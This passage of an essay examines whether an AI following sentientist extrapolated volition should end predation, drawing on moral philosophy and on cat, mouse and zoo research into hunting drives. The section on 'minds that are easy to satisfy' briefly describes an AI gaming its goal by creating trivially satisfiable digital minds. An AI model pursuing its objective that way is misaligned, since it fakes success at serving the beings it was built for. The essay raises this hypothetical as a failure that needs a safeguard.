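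This works well for pizza, because one person's topping doesn't harm anyone else. But the gazelle needs the AI to act against predation. If the two animals' wishes deadlock, the AI leaves predation alone, so the lion gets everything it wanted and the gazelle gets eaten, even though the procedure was meant to give both a say.

A less strict version might favour the gazelle. Yudkowsky treats coherence as a matter of degree, depending on how many people want something, how strongly, and how settled their wishes are. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Prey greatly outnumber large predators, and their wish to escape being eaten is strong.

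Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be cautious. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future, and blocking a plan should be easier than getting one adopted. This caution is hard to apply to a fence. The fence prevents a death, which suggests modest agreement is enough, but it also imposes a new way of life on every lion behind it, which suggests the AI needs much more.

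In the online discussion, Moret explains that he has a less strict version in mind, in which the AI would look for the outcome that made the various volitions as compatible as possible. He isn't sure there are any conflicts that a superintelligence couldn't resolve. He expects the extrapolated volitions of different animals to favour something like the abolitionist programme, the plan to end suffering that Pearce advocates, unless they preferred uplift. He gives no separate argument that lions would agree. It is easy to believe that gazelles would, but a lion that kept its drive to hunt might accept the programme only if it still had something to chase.

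Arbital's advice about helping two people at once supports the same conclusion. If you can bring only one kind of juice, you should look for one that both people like. Failing that, you should look for one that the first person likes and the second doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. Gazelles might strongly prefer that lions be given cultivated meat and a moving lure, and lions might not much mind. The animals' wishes would then nearly cohere. If lions minded a great deal, the AI would have to choose between lions and gazelles, and a coin toss is a poor way to choose when one side could lose its life.

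### Minds that are easy to satisfy

Moret describes how an AI that tries to fulfil wishes might cheat by creating beings whose wishes are easy to fulfil. If the AI served everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create an enormous number of digital minds that wanted something trivial, give it to them, and count that as success. Their wishes would outweigh those of humans and animals.

To prevent this, Moret would have the AI serve only the beings that exist when it makes each decision. New beings would join the extrapolation base once they existed, and the AI would consult them about later decisions. The existing beings would know this, so they would have good reason not to ask for huge numbers of trivial minds.

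Moret doesn't apply this safeguard to predators, but redesigning them seems to raise a related worry. If an AI replaced a thousand tigers that want to hunt with a thousand that are happy to graze, more tigers would have what they want, but none of the tigers that wanted to hunt would have gained anything. If the AI counted the new tigers' contentment as success in meeting tigers' wishes, it would have done on a small scale what Moret feared.

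The resemblance is only partial. A grazing tiger could have a rich life, whereas Moret's digital minds might want nothing worth having. A thousand new tigers also wouldn't outvote everyone else. Most importantly, people who want to redesign predators want to spare prey, and they could defend the plan without counting the new tigers' easy satisfaction in its favour. Moret's safeguard would require them to defend it that way. The safeguard would also apply to living tigers. An AI that drugged a tiger to remove its wish to hunt would have to justify this by the tiger's volition beforehand, and couldn't cite its satisfaction afterwards.

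The safeguard could, however, count against slow genetic programmes. The gazelles alive today will be dead long before tigers evolve into grazers, so such a programme would do little for any gazelle the AI now consults. Future gazelles would count only to the extent that existing beings cared about them. Humans might care a good deal, and so might the extrapolated gazelles, if they cared about their descendants. But if few did, the AI would tend to favour measures that work at once, such as fences, over the heritable changes that McMahan and Bruers and colleagues discuss, even though fences frustrate living predators most.

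### What to leave to a future AI

AI companies now shape their systems' values mainly through training, without working out what anyone would want on reflection. People who want those values to include animals have to decide what to teach. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, which introduced the advocacy group's newsletter on the subject in 2026, notes that animal advocates disagree about how the world should change. They could avoid the hardest questions while they had too little power to act on the answers.

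In another essay from the newsletter, Anima International asks which of these questions people should settle now. The essay arranges possible goals from broad principles, such as compassion and fairness, to specific outcomes, such as using gene drives to abolish suffering in wild animals. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that offspring inherit more often than normal, so it can spread through a wild population. The essay recommends settling the basic values now and leaving difficult practical and quantitative questions to more capable AI. Its author is over 98% confident that it is a mistake to give animals almost no moral weight, but only about 85% confident that AI should aim to reduce suffering and increase happiness, since autonomy may matter more.

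The doubt about autonomy matters for predators because a broad value can largely settle a specific question. An AI that aims to reduce suffering already has McMahan's reason to end predation, and would mostly need to find out whether it could do so safely. An AI that gives priority to wild animals' autonomy would start closer to Donaldson and Kymlicka's position. Teaching an AI only compassion and fairness leaves more questions open, including what is fair to a predator such as a tiger.

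Animal Ethics proposes a minimum rule that AI systems should avoid causing significant suffering or frustrating important interests when they can do so without much sacrifice of their other goals. This rule has a similar problem. The AI doesn't cause a lion's kill, but it may well frustrate an important interest of the lion if it puts up a fence. Read literally, the rule protects the lion from the AI but doesn't require the AI to protect the gazelle.

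Anima International also considers training AI on many cases that are fairly uncontroversial among animal advocates, such as having a purchasing system choose higher-welfare eggs at a reasonable extra cost. The AI might learn a general policy from these cases and apply it to harder questions, including whether to use gene drives to end predation. The essay leaves open whether we would endorse the result. There is reason to doubt that we would, because in the egg case a person pays a little more to spare a hen, and nobody has to thwart one animal to save another. An AI could get every case like this right without learning anything about how to treat a predator.

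A reader's comment on the essay is pessimistic about something like Moret's idea. The reader lists many unsettled questions about managing nature and expects them to become more muddled if people tried to work out animals' own preferences and balance them all. The reader adds that some animals may have a sense of what matters about themselves that is alien to ours. Even so, working out animals' preferences would be a more modest project than SCEV, because researchers could study what a tiger chooses without guessing what it would want on reflection.

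Existing tests reveal little about how language models would handle predation. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses a benchmark called ANIMA, which gives each question two possible answers that use many of the same words but take different stances on animal welfare. Its ten categories include wild animals and wildlife management, but none is specifically about predation. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests AI agents' own conduct by measuring whether they will give something up to avoid killing animals.

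Two informal polls by the software company Opper come closer. In *Should we let wild animals suffer*, all six models rejected the view that natural suffering is exempt from moral concern. One of them, Grok 4, listed predation among the causes, but it suggested vaccination and habitat management as remedies, neither of which would stop predation. In *Should we eliminate wild animals to prevent suffering*, the models all answered no, warning of ecological collapse and human hubris. Both results fit any of the four positions on predators, since even McMahan would end predation only if doing so caused no greater harm. A more useful test would give a model control of an imaginary reserve with cultivated meat, safe birth control and convincing lures, and see whether the model still let its tigers hunt.

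## Whether an interest in harming others counts at all

Moret's phrase "corrupted" preferences suggests that designers might exclude a wish to harm others from an AI's value target. If they may do so, they don't need to find out how much a tiger misses hunting. Sentientism permits such a rule as long as it applies to people who hunt deer as well as to lions.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called rules of this kind "input filters". Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that someone who uses a filter refuses to count certain desires when adding up what everybody wants. The classic arguments for filters concern bigots and sadists, so it is an open question whether those arguments also apply to predators such as lions.

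### Malice, injustice and other people's business

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued that morality should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, with two corrections. The first replaces people's actual preferences with the "true" preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. This resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolation. The second removes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive the first. Harsanyi reasoned that our moral commitments to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so his other preferences still count.

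Moret would need a separate moral rule, such as Harsanyi's second correction, if lions still wanted to hunt after reflection. But Harsanyi's list includes only attitudes towards others' good or bad fortune, and a lion may have no such attitude.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls excluded interests according to what satisfying them requires, whatever the motive. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what position in society they would occupy or what they would want from life. When they agree to equal liberty, they also agree not to press claims that would violate it. A man who later finds that he enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, however intense it is. *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, a dissertation chapter on the book, quotes his conclusion that "interests requiring the violation of justice have no value". This rules out the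 interest of a slave owner who bears his slaves no ill will and only wants cheap cotton, which Harsanyi's list would not exclude.

In a 1976 essay on university admissions in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a third filter, which separates *personal* from *external* preferences. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and an external preference is about what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that if officials count external preferences, a person's prospects depend partly on how much others respect or like him, so the officials no longer treat him as an equal.

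Dworkin would also leave out kind external preferences. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from his own wish and from somebody else's, which Dworkin called double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that leaving these wishes out is a form of undercounting. Chang accepts Dworkin's distinction but thinks the charge of double counting persuades only people who have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count.

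Dworkin's filter would have a perverse effect on CEV, which consults only humans. Human concern for gazelles is an external preference, so an AI using the filter would discard it, and the gazelles would lose their only protection. Under SCEV, a gazelle's wish not to be eaten is a personal preference and counts whatever people think of gazelles. The filter would then exclude people's wishes about whether lions should go on hunting, and only the animals' own preferences would count.

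### The reply that every pleasure counts

Classical utilitarians count all pleasures, including pleasure in others' pain. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham considers a man who enjoys the thought of his enemy's pain. He wrote that even this "wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good", and that until bad consequences arrive it is as good as any other that is no more intense. On this view, cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the victims.

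The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended the same view in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with Bernard Williams. He imagined a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that others exist and are in torment, and is delighted by it. Smart thought this universe better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same delusion, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt. He admitted that the case is repugnant, but attributed our reaction to experience of sadists who do harm. He compared it to the disgust we would feel for cheese if someone had given us an electric shock every time we tasted it.

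Smart also remarked that a dog may enjoy chasing a rat as much as a mathematician enjoys solving a problem. For him and Bentham, a lion's pleasure in hunting counts in full, and the AI has to judge whether the gazelle loses more than the lion gains.

Critics worry about cases in which the victim's loss is smaller than everybody else's gain. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that numbers matter as well as intensity, because with enough persecutors and few enough victims, the total gain from persecution will exceed the total loss.

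The economist Amartya Sen objected to looking only at how well off people are. In his example, a government can make a poor man better off either by giving him some of a rich man's wealth or by letting him torture the rich man for pleasure, and each man would be exactly as well off under either policy. Anyone who considers only their welfare must call the policies equally good, which is very hard to accept. But the torturer both bears ill will and needs a victim, so the example doesn't settle which of these should disqualify an interest. Lions are a better test because they probably need a victim without bearing it any ill will.

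### What a lion wants from a hunt

McMahan quotes John Stuart Mill, who called the life of animals an "odious scene of violence and tyranny". Tyrants generally know that other people have feelings, and some enjoy hurting them. A lion might want its prey to suffer, but it might instead want to kill it, or only to chase and catch it.

We can separate these by imagining changes to the hunt. Suppose a gazelle ran and struggled as usual but felt no fear or pain. A lion that wanted the gazelle to suffer would not get what it wanted, but it is hard to believe that any real lion would care, since it would first need some idea of what the gazelle feels. A cat that keeps releasing a mouse and catching it again gets more chasing that way, so this apparent cruelty is poor evidence that the cat wants the mouse to suffer.

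Suppose the lion runs down and seizes something that was never alive. This would satisfy a desire to chase and capture, but not a desire to kill. Studies of what drives hunting may help to show which desire the lion has, and it could have both.

A filter against malice excludes only the wish for suffering, so it leaves nearly all of a lion's interest in hunting intact. Dworkin's filter probably does the same, because a lion wants to do something itself and has no view about how gazelles in general should fare. The kill is a borderline case because it is something the lion achieves and also something that happens to the gazelle. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good", and that on a broad enough definition any external preference can be classed as a personal one.

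A filter aimed at harmful means has a much larger effect, because an AI using it disregards any satisfaction that requires harming a victim. It would disregard a lion's pleasure in the kill, and also in a chase that ends in a gazelle's death, even if the lion cared only about the chase. It would still count the pleasure of chasing a lure. Nussbaum's refusal to protect harmful capabilities has much the same result.

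A rule that excludes interests in harming others has to be limited to cases where the victim is a means to the end, because almost everything we do harms somebody. A farmer who ploughs a field kills mice, but he would do just as well if the field had no mice in it, whereas a lion can't hunt without prey. Even with this limit, the AI's designers would have to decide how much harm is enough to exclude an interest, since a gazelle that escapes has suffered only a fright.

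### Wishes that a lion cannot revise

Rawls expected people to adjust their aims to the principles of justice. A bigot may manage to find other pleasures if we tell him to, but a lion can't, and it never agreed to any principles. Rawls also acknowledged, in a passage that *Rawls's Theory of Justice* quotes, that his theory seems to leave out how we should treat animals. His reason for ignoring unjust interests therefore doesn't apply to hunting by lions, and anyone who wants a harmful-means filter for them needs another reason.

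The best argument I know of starts from the victim. A man who will die without a new kidney has no claim to his neighbour's, even if he wishes the neighbour well and did nothing to cause his own illness. But his interest in living clearly still counts, so his doctors should look for a willing donor and keep him on dialysis in the meantime.

A lion's interest in hunting may likewise matter a good deal without entitling it to a gazelle. This rule is weaker than Rawls's, which would give the interest no value at all. It suits animals better because it doesn't treat them as if they had broken an agreement.

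It also avoids the mistake of ignoring the predator's frustration. Chang reports Williams's suggestion that utilitarians could ignore distress that people feel only because they hold irrational views, such as a prejudiced majority's discomfort at having a minority nearby. A lion's distress behind a fence doesn't come from a view, so argument can't relieve it. An AI that refuses to supply a gazelle must still count this suffering as a reason to help the lion in another way.

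### Innocent threats

An *innocent threat* endangers someone's life but is not to blame, like a toddler who points a loaded gun at his sister. The comparison with predators is awkward for Regan, who held that a wolf can't violate a sheep's rights because it is not a moral agent. The toddler is not a moral agent either. If he can't violate his sister's rights, it is unclear why justice would require anyone to protect her. And if the only way to protect her is to hurt him, doing so seems to violate his own rights.

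Ebert and Machan (2012), in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals*, argue that in some cases Regan's theory does imply a duty not to help the person in danger, which contradicts his own moral beliefs. He could avoid this by accepting that beings who are not moral agents can violate rights. But then lions violate the rights of gazelles, and humans ought to regulate predation. Ebert and Machan find it more plausible to reject the concept of rights that leads to this conclusion. They suggest either denying that animals have rights or adopting what they call a "libertarian-ish" theory of animal rights. Denying animal rights doesn't do much to help a sentientist avoid the conclusion about predation, because the gazelle's interest in staying alive counts whether or not it has a right to life.

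Innocence matters, but it mainly protects a predator from blame. Benatar, in a reply to the philosopher Peter Alward, discusses an argument that distinguishes "blameworthy" killings from "prevent-worthy" ones. Sapontzis made the same point with the child and the cat. Alward also considered whether need justifies a lion's kills, as it might justify an innocent person in killing somebody because a gunman will otherwise shoot her. He thought the cases differ because a lion has to kill again and again. The comparison doesn't apply to a lion that people feed, which doesn't need to kill.

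Innocence also limits what others may do to stop a threat, though it doesn't give the lion a claim to go on killing. Philosophers disagree about whether you may kill an innocent threat to save a life, but hardly anyone would hesitate to take the gun away from the toddler. Putting up a fence is much more like taking the gun away than like shooting the child. Since the lion has done nothing wrong, it shouldn't bear more of the burden than it must, which is a further reason to give it a lure.

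A defender of predators could reply that the gazelle may have no claim to rescue either. Simmons (2009), in *Animals, Predators, the Right to Life, and the Duty to Save Lives*, argues that animals can have a right to life even if humans have no duty to protect them from predators. If so, people may leave the lion alone because they do not owe the gazelle protection, but this does not entitle the lion to its prey.

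Anyone who supplies the prey bears more responsibility than a bystander. *Human Responsibility for Predation* examines the philosopher Josh Milburn's view that predation normally violates no rights, but does when a human is sufficiently responsible for it. The relevant factors include foreseeably increasing the risk of predation, intending it, and having a special responsibility for the predator. All three apply to a keeper who releases a live gazelle into a tiger's enclosure. At least the first would apply to an AI that ran a reserve and opened the gate between lions and gazelles, even if the lions were innocent.

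### The same pleasure from a gazelle and a lure

Suppose a lion gets 10 units of pleasure from chasing and catching a gazelle, and the same amount from a lure. The gazelle loses 200 units through pain and early death. The numbers are invented, and adding them up is only one way to weigh interests, but they illustrate what each filter changes.

| Rule | Live gazelle | Lure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 − 200 = −190 | +10 |
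| Malice filter | 10 − 200 = −190 | +10 |
| Harmful-means filter | 0 − 200 = −200 | +10 |

All three rules protect the gazelle here and give the same reason to provide the lure. Providing it becomes a duty if the burden on others is small enough. The malice filter doesn't change these results because the lion isn't malicious.

The gazelle's protection is less secure if many lions benefit from its death. If thirty lions took turns chasing the same gazelle before the last one killed it, and each got 10 units of pleasure, the total would be 300 − 200 = +100 with either no filter or the malice filter, so under both the AI should allow the hunt. With the harmful-means filter, the total would still be −200.

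A lion that did want its prey to suffer, and mistook the lure for a suffering animal, would be like Smart's deluded sadist. Smart would count its 10 units of pleasure. Harsanyi would exclude them, so he would see no reason to provide the lure for the lion's pleasure, even though the lure harms nobody. Under the harmful-means filter they would count, because the lion gets them without harming anyone. That seems the better result, at least for an animal that can't help what it wants.

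The example assumes that the lure is as good for the lion as the gazelle. If the lion got only 6 units from the lure, the missing 4 would be its unmet hunting interest. With no filter, or with the malice filter, those 4 units would remain a reason to let the lion hunt, though a weak one compared with the gazelle's 200. Under the harmful-means filter, they could never be a reason to supply a gazelle, but they could be a reason to build a better lure if one would provide them. If only a real kill could provide them, the lion would have to go without them, and on the weaker version of the rule it would still be worse off.

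## What predators lose when they cannot hunt

How much a lion loses by chasing a lure instead of a gazelle depends first on what it gets from hunting besides the meal. Laboratory studies of cats and mice provide some evidence about what drives these animals to hunt. Zoos also provide evidence, because they feed their predators well but seldom let them hunt.

### Where the hunt ends and the meal begins

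Biologists divide a hunt into an *appetitive* phase, in which the animal pursues a goal, and a *consummatory* phase, which begins once it has reached the goal. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, a review of brain research (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), places orienting, chasing, attacking and even the killing bite in the appetitive phase, and only eating in the consummatory phase. A keeper who brings meat therefore replaces only the last part of the sequence.

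The earlier parts of a hunt matter only if the animal wants to do them for their own sake, but evolution may have made hunting attractive in itself. A predator that looked for prey only when it was starving would often find nothing in time, so predators with a standing urge to hunt probably left more young. Similarly, people are still interested in sex when they don't want children.

### How to recognise a behavioural need

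A *behavioural need* is a behaviour that an animal has an inner drive to perform, so that preventing it harms the animal even when the behaviour's purpose is met in another way. If hunting is a behavioural need, feeding a predator doesn't remove its need to hunt.

Much of the research on such needs concerns hens. Shortly before laying, a hen searches for a nest site even in a bare cage, so the urge must come largely from inside her. Hens also run from hawks, but a hen that never sees a hawk has no pent-up need to flee. The difference matters to keepers because they can prevent an urge with an external cause by removing whatever triggers it.

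Researchers can also measure how hard an animal will work for the chance to do something. In 2001 the biologist Georgia Mason and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that farmed mink would push heavily weighted doors to reach a pool of water. After a day shut out of the pool, the mink's levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about as much as they did after a day without food.

Another sign is *rebound*. Hens deprived of loose litter dust-bathe more than usual when they get it back, as though the urge had been building up. Animals may also show distress through stress hormones or *stereotypies*, repetitive behaviours such as pacing that have no apparent function.

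Any one of these signs can be misleading. An animal may work hard for something it would never have missed if it hadn't encountered it, and it may use something more after going without it partly because the thing is novel again. The evidence that an animal needs something is strongest when several signs are present, as they are for the mink and its pool.

### Cats that left their dinner

In the best-known experiment on hunting in cats, published in 1976, Robert Adamec kept six cats without food for 48 hours and then tested which of six foods they liked best, including salmon, tinned cat food and freshly killed rat. On later days he let each hungry cat eat for 45 seconds before he introduced a live rat about four feet away. Every time, the cat left its food and attacked the rat. According to the veterinary encyclopedia WikiVet, the cats then carried the dead rat to the food, went back to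 their meal and showed almost no interest in eating the rat.

Hunger alone can't easily explain this, because the cats already had food in front of them, sometimes a food they preferred to rat. But the experiment doesn't show that a cat without rats is missing anything. A rat will probably be gone before the cat finishes eating, while the food will still be there later, so a cat does well to respond to the rat first. Its urge might begin when the rat appears and end when the rat is dead. Adamec's cats had also gone two days without food, so the experiment is weaker evidence about well-fed cats than people sometimes suppose.

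WikiVet's article suggests that cats don't need to be hungry to hunt, but that hunger makes them hunt harder. It reports that a hungry cat takes on larger prey and kills it sooner, so its conclusion that hunting and hunger are independent of each other is too strong.

In 1964 Warren Roberts and Harold Kiess tested whether cats would work for the chance to attack. They passed a weak electric current through the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, at points where it made cats attack rats. During stimulation, the cats learned their way through a maze to reach a rat. So the current gave them a goal that they would learn something new to achieve, rather than just triggering a biting reflex. But because the experimenters created the urge, the experiment doesn't show how often or how strongly cats feel it in ordinary life.

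In an account of research on aggression in cats, the National Academies distinguish defensive attack, which has the unpleasant qualities of fear, from the "quiet biting attack" of a hunting cat, which stalks its victim and bites the back of its neck. Researchers associate this hunting behaviour with reward. That supports the view that a predator needs a victim but bears it no ill will.

### Hunting circuits in mice

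Laboratory mice will chase and kill crickets, and researchers can study their brains much more precisely than they could study cats' brains in the 1960s. Using optogenetics, they make chosen brain cells sensitive to light, then switch them on or off through an optical fibre while the mouse moves about.

In 2017 Wenfei Han, Ivan de Araujo and their colleagues used this method on the central amygdala, a region that helps to control both feeding and defence. When they switched on its cells, mice attacked insects and even artificial prey. One pathway from the region controlled pursuit, and another controlled the jaw and neck muscles used in biting. Destroying the biting pathway halved the force of the mice's bite. De Araujo said in a news release, *Scientists switch on predatory kill instinct in mice* (2017), that these animals failed to deliver the killing bite. Damaging the pursuit pathway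 disrupted the chase.

A mouse's brain can therefore produce a chase without a kill. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to let predators hunt without harming prey, but the finding is about how the brain controls movement, and it doesn't show that a mouse that chased but never killed would be content.

*Zona incerta GABAergic neurons integrate prey-related sensory signals* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) bears more directly on what mice want. The researchers studied a group of cells in the zona incerta, a thin layer deep in the brain. Switching these cells on made mice hunt both live and artificial prey more readily, and switching them off impaired hunting. The researchers also permanently disabled the cells' chemical signalling in six mice. These mice became poor hunters but ate as much ordinary food each day as six mice with working cells.

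The mice would also work to have the cells switched on. To get three seconds of light, a mouse had to poke its nose into a hole, and the number of pokes required rose by two after each reward. Five mice kept poking as the requirement rose, though the same stimulation did not make them eat more. The effect was weaker when Zhao and colleagues lit only the far ends of the pathway. Five mice then poked slightly more than usual, but the requirement at which they gave up was not significantly higher.

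Other mouse studies separate hunting from eating. *A subcortical excitatory circuit for sensory-triggered predatory hunting in mice* describes cells whose signals rose and fell with attacks on prey but not with feeding afterwards. In *Periaqueductal gray neurons encode the sequential motor program in hunting behavior*, researchers destroyed some of the inputs to a hunting area in the midbrain. The mice took longer to attack and capture their prey but spent about as long eating it.

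The mice that poked their noses into the hole were working for light in their brains, not for a cricket, so their behavior doesn't show that mice enjoy hunting. Wanting something is also different from enjoying it, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long argued. A heavy smoker can crave every cigarette and get little pleasure from any of them. If hunting were like that, losing the chance to hunt would hurt a predator while the craving lasted, but a predator that never developed the craving would be no worse off.

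The cells may not be specific to hunting either. Reviewers of the recent preprint *Demonstrating the ability of GABAergic cells in the zona incerta* report that raising or lowering the activity of such cells changed how hard animals would work for a reward. The 2023 review by Zhao and colleagues links the zona incerta to an interest in novelty and suggests that hunting may be one form of a more general drive to investigate. It also describes a different circuit that made mice chase moving objects and kill crickets without eating them. If the drive is that general, a predator might satisfy much of it by exploring.

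The mouse experiments also bear on whether the urge to hunt has an internal cause. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* points out that in several of them, stimulation produced hunting only when prey, or something like it, was present. Without any, stimulating the zona incerta produced only fragments of the behaviour. This suggests that these circuits mostly strengthen a response to prey rather than send the animal looking for it. If tigers are similar, whether a tiger can see the gazelles through the fence matters a great deal. Keeping the gazelles behind a solid wall, where the tiger can't hear or smell them, might prevent much of the frustration at almost no cost. But wild predators spend hours searching before they meet any prey, so something must get them moving. The experiments may not show what does, because a mouse placed in a small arena with a cricket has no need to search.

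### Pacing in zoos

Many captive carnivores pace the same path for hours. Zoo researchers long suspected that frustration at not hunting caused the pacing, partly because it peaks just before feeding time and tends to decrease when keepers make the animals forage. But an animal that was only waiting for food might also pace most before a meal.

Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason looked for a better test in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (2003). If frustrated hunting causes pacing, the species that depend most on hunting in the wild should pace most in zoos, but if confinement causes it, the species that roam furthest should. Clubb and Mason compared records from 33 species and found that those that roam further in the wild tended to pace more and lose a larger proportion of their infants. *Zoo Carnivores Need More Space* (Francisco 2003) reports that polar bears paced for about 25%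 of the day and lost 65% of their infants, while brown bears, which can live in far smaller ranges, paced for 10% of the day and lost hardly any. Time spent hunting made no difference, although Clubb and Mason had expected it to matter most. An official of the American zoo association called their method "highly simplistic" because it did not allow for differences between zoos.

Mason and a larger team repeated the work with more data in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues, 2016). They set stricter standards for including a species, which left 23, and accounted for some differences in housing. Species with large home ranges again paced more, but the link between roaming and infant deaths did not reappear, even though the new records covered more than 25,000 births.

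This time one feature of hunting did predict pacing. Species that chase prey over long distances, such as cheetahs, paced more than species that make short dashes. Kroshko and colleagues call this the first evidence of its kind to implicate hunting, and suggest that pursuit may be a behavioural need for such animals. The result is fragile, because only five species had the necessary data. They also tested six other aspects of foraging, including how often each species hunts and kills, and found no effect. If none of the seven mattered and the tests were independent, chance would still produce at least one result this strong about 8% of the time (1 − 0.988⁷ ≈ 0.08).

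Comparing hunting species with one another could miss a harm that affects them all equally, because they would all pace more and none would stand out. But the order Carnivora also includes animals that hunt very little, and Kroshko and colleagues found that its more carnivorous species paced no more than those that eat mostly plants. If being unable to hunt did great harm to all hunters, they would probably have paced more than the plant-eaters, unless zoos fail plant-eaters just as badly in some other way.

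### Hunting, space or choice?

A wolf in a zoo cannot hunt, travel far or choose where it lives. Comparisons between species can separate the effects of these losses only if some species depend heavily on doing one of these things and not on the others.

Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, tried to find out which aspect of roaming matters. Their key measure treats a species' yearly range as a circle and divides the distance the animal travels in a day by the circle's circumference. A red fox scores 1.17, because it could walk round its range in less than a day. A wolf, which uses one small part of its range for a while and then moves to another, scores 0.08.

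Across 19 species, the lower this ratio, the more the animals paced. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in pacing, or 44% without polar bears, which are an extreme case. Species with low ratios also lost more of their young in zoos. Distance travelled per day did not predict pacing, and neither did range size once the researchers controlled for the ratio and excluded polar bears. So a lack of exercise, or even of space as such, doesn't seem to be the problem. Bandeli and colleagues think that itinerant animals may miss making decisions, meeting new things or solving problems.

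They add that opportunities to hunt will not address the underlying cause of the problem. Their own analysis gives limited support for this, because they compared pacing only with features that go with a large range. The share of hunted meat in a species' diet was not one of these features, so they dropped it before they looked at pacing. The negative result on hunting comes mainly from the earlier studies.

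Hunting and choice are also hard to tell apart. A wolf moves on largely because prey has become scarce or wary, and deciding where to look next is part of the hunt. Giant pandas may help to separate the two, because they eat bamboo but move between sites so often that their ratio is only 0.04. If captive pandas pace as much as hunters that move as often, the lack of prey can't be the main cause. Coyotes, by contrast, chase prey over long distances but have a high ratio of 0.86. Kroshko and colleagues cite them as a species at risk, whereas Bandeli and colleagues predict that they should do well in captivity. Good records of how coyotes fare in many zoos would test fairly directly whether the chase matters.

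These studies also provide little evidence about animals that don't pace, because the researchers measured how much time pacing animals spent pacing, not how many animals paced. Some animals respond to stress by becoming inactive, so a tiger that lies quietly all day may be content or may be stressed.

### What hunting costs the hunter

A fed predator avoids the wasted energy and danger of hunting in the wild. In the early 1960s, the biologist David Mech watched wolves on Isle Royale in Lake Superior test 77 moose and kill six. The other attempts used up energy and brought no food, and a moose can kill a wolf with a kick. Zhao and colleagues note in their review that a cheetah may have to run at 93 kilometres an hour to catch an impala, and that larger predators may attack a hunter while it is busy with its prey.

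Hunger, disease and other predators also kill many of the young. Between 39% and 76% of wild red fox cubs die before they are a year old, compared with under 26% in zoos, according to figures collected by Bandeli and colleagues. A red fox that could choose between the two lives might well give up hunting. Captivity doesn't protect every species so well. Polar bears lose about 52% of their cubs in zoos and an estimated 45% in the wild. Captive polar bears that pace do so for about half the time they are observed.

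A zoo tiger's day should be compared with a typical day for a wild tiger, not with the best ten minutes of its week. But only some of the harms of wild hunting should be subtracted from the hunting interest, because many of them exist only when an animal must hunt to eat. Missing a gazelle is a disaster for a starving lion, but a fed lion may just have had a good run. Since the hunting interest leaves out the need for food, injury counts against it but hunger doesn't.

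### Frustration and pleasures an animal does not miss

A predator that cannot hunt might suffer from an urge it cannot act on, like a smoker on a long flight. Or it might go without something it would have enjoyed and not feel the lack, like someone who has never tasted a mango. The difference matters to McMahan because he gives suffering more weight than missed pleasures, but Nussbaum would count the unused abilities as a loss in either case.

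Kroshko and colleagues describe two possible explanations for pacing. One is that the animals are frustrated because they want to range and can't. In that case, animals caught in the wild as adults should pace most, because they know what they are missing. The other is that growing up in a dull enclosure impairs the brain, in which case animals born in captivity should pace most. The team hoped to test this but abandoned the plan because it could find out where only about 15% of the animals were born. Pacing is also hard to stop without drugs once it has developed, so an animal may go on pacing after the original cause has gone.

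Both explanations describe a harm, but they differ on how a tiger born behind the fence would fare. If frustration depends on having hunted before, such a tiger might feel little of it and would mostly lose pleasures it doesn't miss. If a dull upbringing damages the brain, the captive-born tiger could be worse off than one caught in the wild, and a richer enclosure might protect it even without prey. Adamec's cats suggest that a tiger could also be calm for months and then become frustrated on the day a deer wandered past.

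The evidence for tigers is thin. They are among the species in the pacing studies, so the findings on roaming are fairly relevant to them. Jake Veasey's *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals* (2020) reports that a panel of experts ranked foraging as the most important psychological priority for adult Amur tigers, and ranked walking, exploring and maintaining a territory highly too. This is informed opinion, and foraging includes finding food as well as killing it. We can't infer how strongly a tiger wants to stalk a deer from a mouse that pokes its nose into a hole. Domestic cats are closer relatives, and since they will leave a meal to kill, it would be surprising if tigers had no such urge. But a house cat hunts small animals many times a day, while a tiger may live for a week on one large kill, so how often the urge returns could differ a good deal between the two species.

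An experiment like the one with the mink could help measure it. Keepers could put a moving lure behind a heavy door on some days and a new area to explore on others, and see how much weight well-fed tigers would push to reach each. They could then lock the door for a week and check for raised stress hormones, and for a rebound in chasing when it opened. Mason's mink were offered the pool they wanted, but the tigers would be offered a lure instead of prey. Their effort would show how much they wanted to chase something, but not how much harder they would work for a deer.

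## Do substitutes satisfy the drive to hunt?

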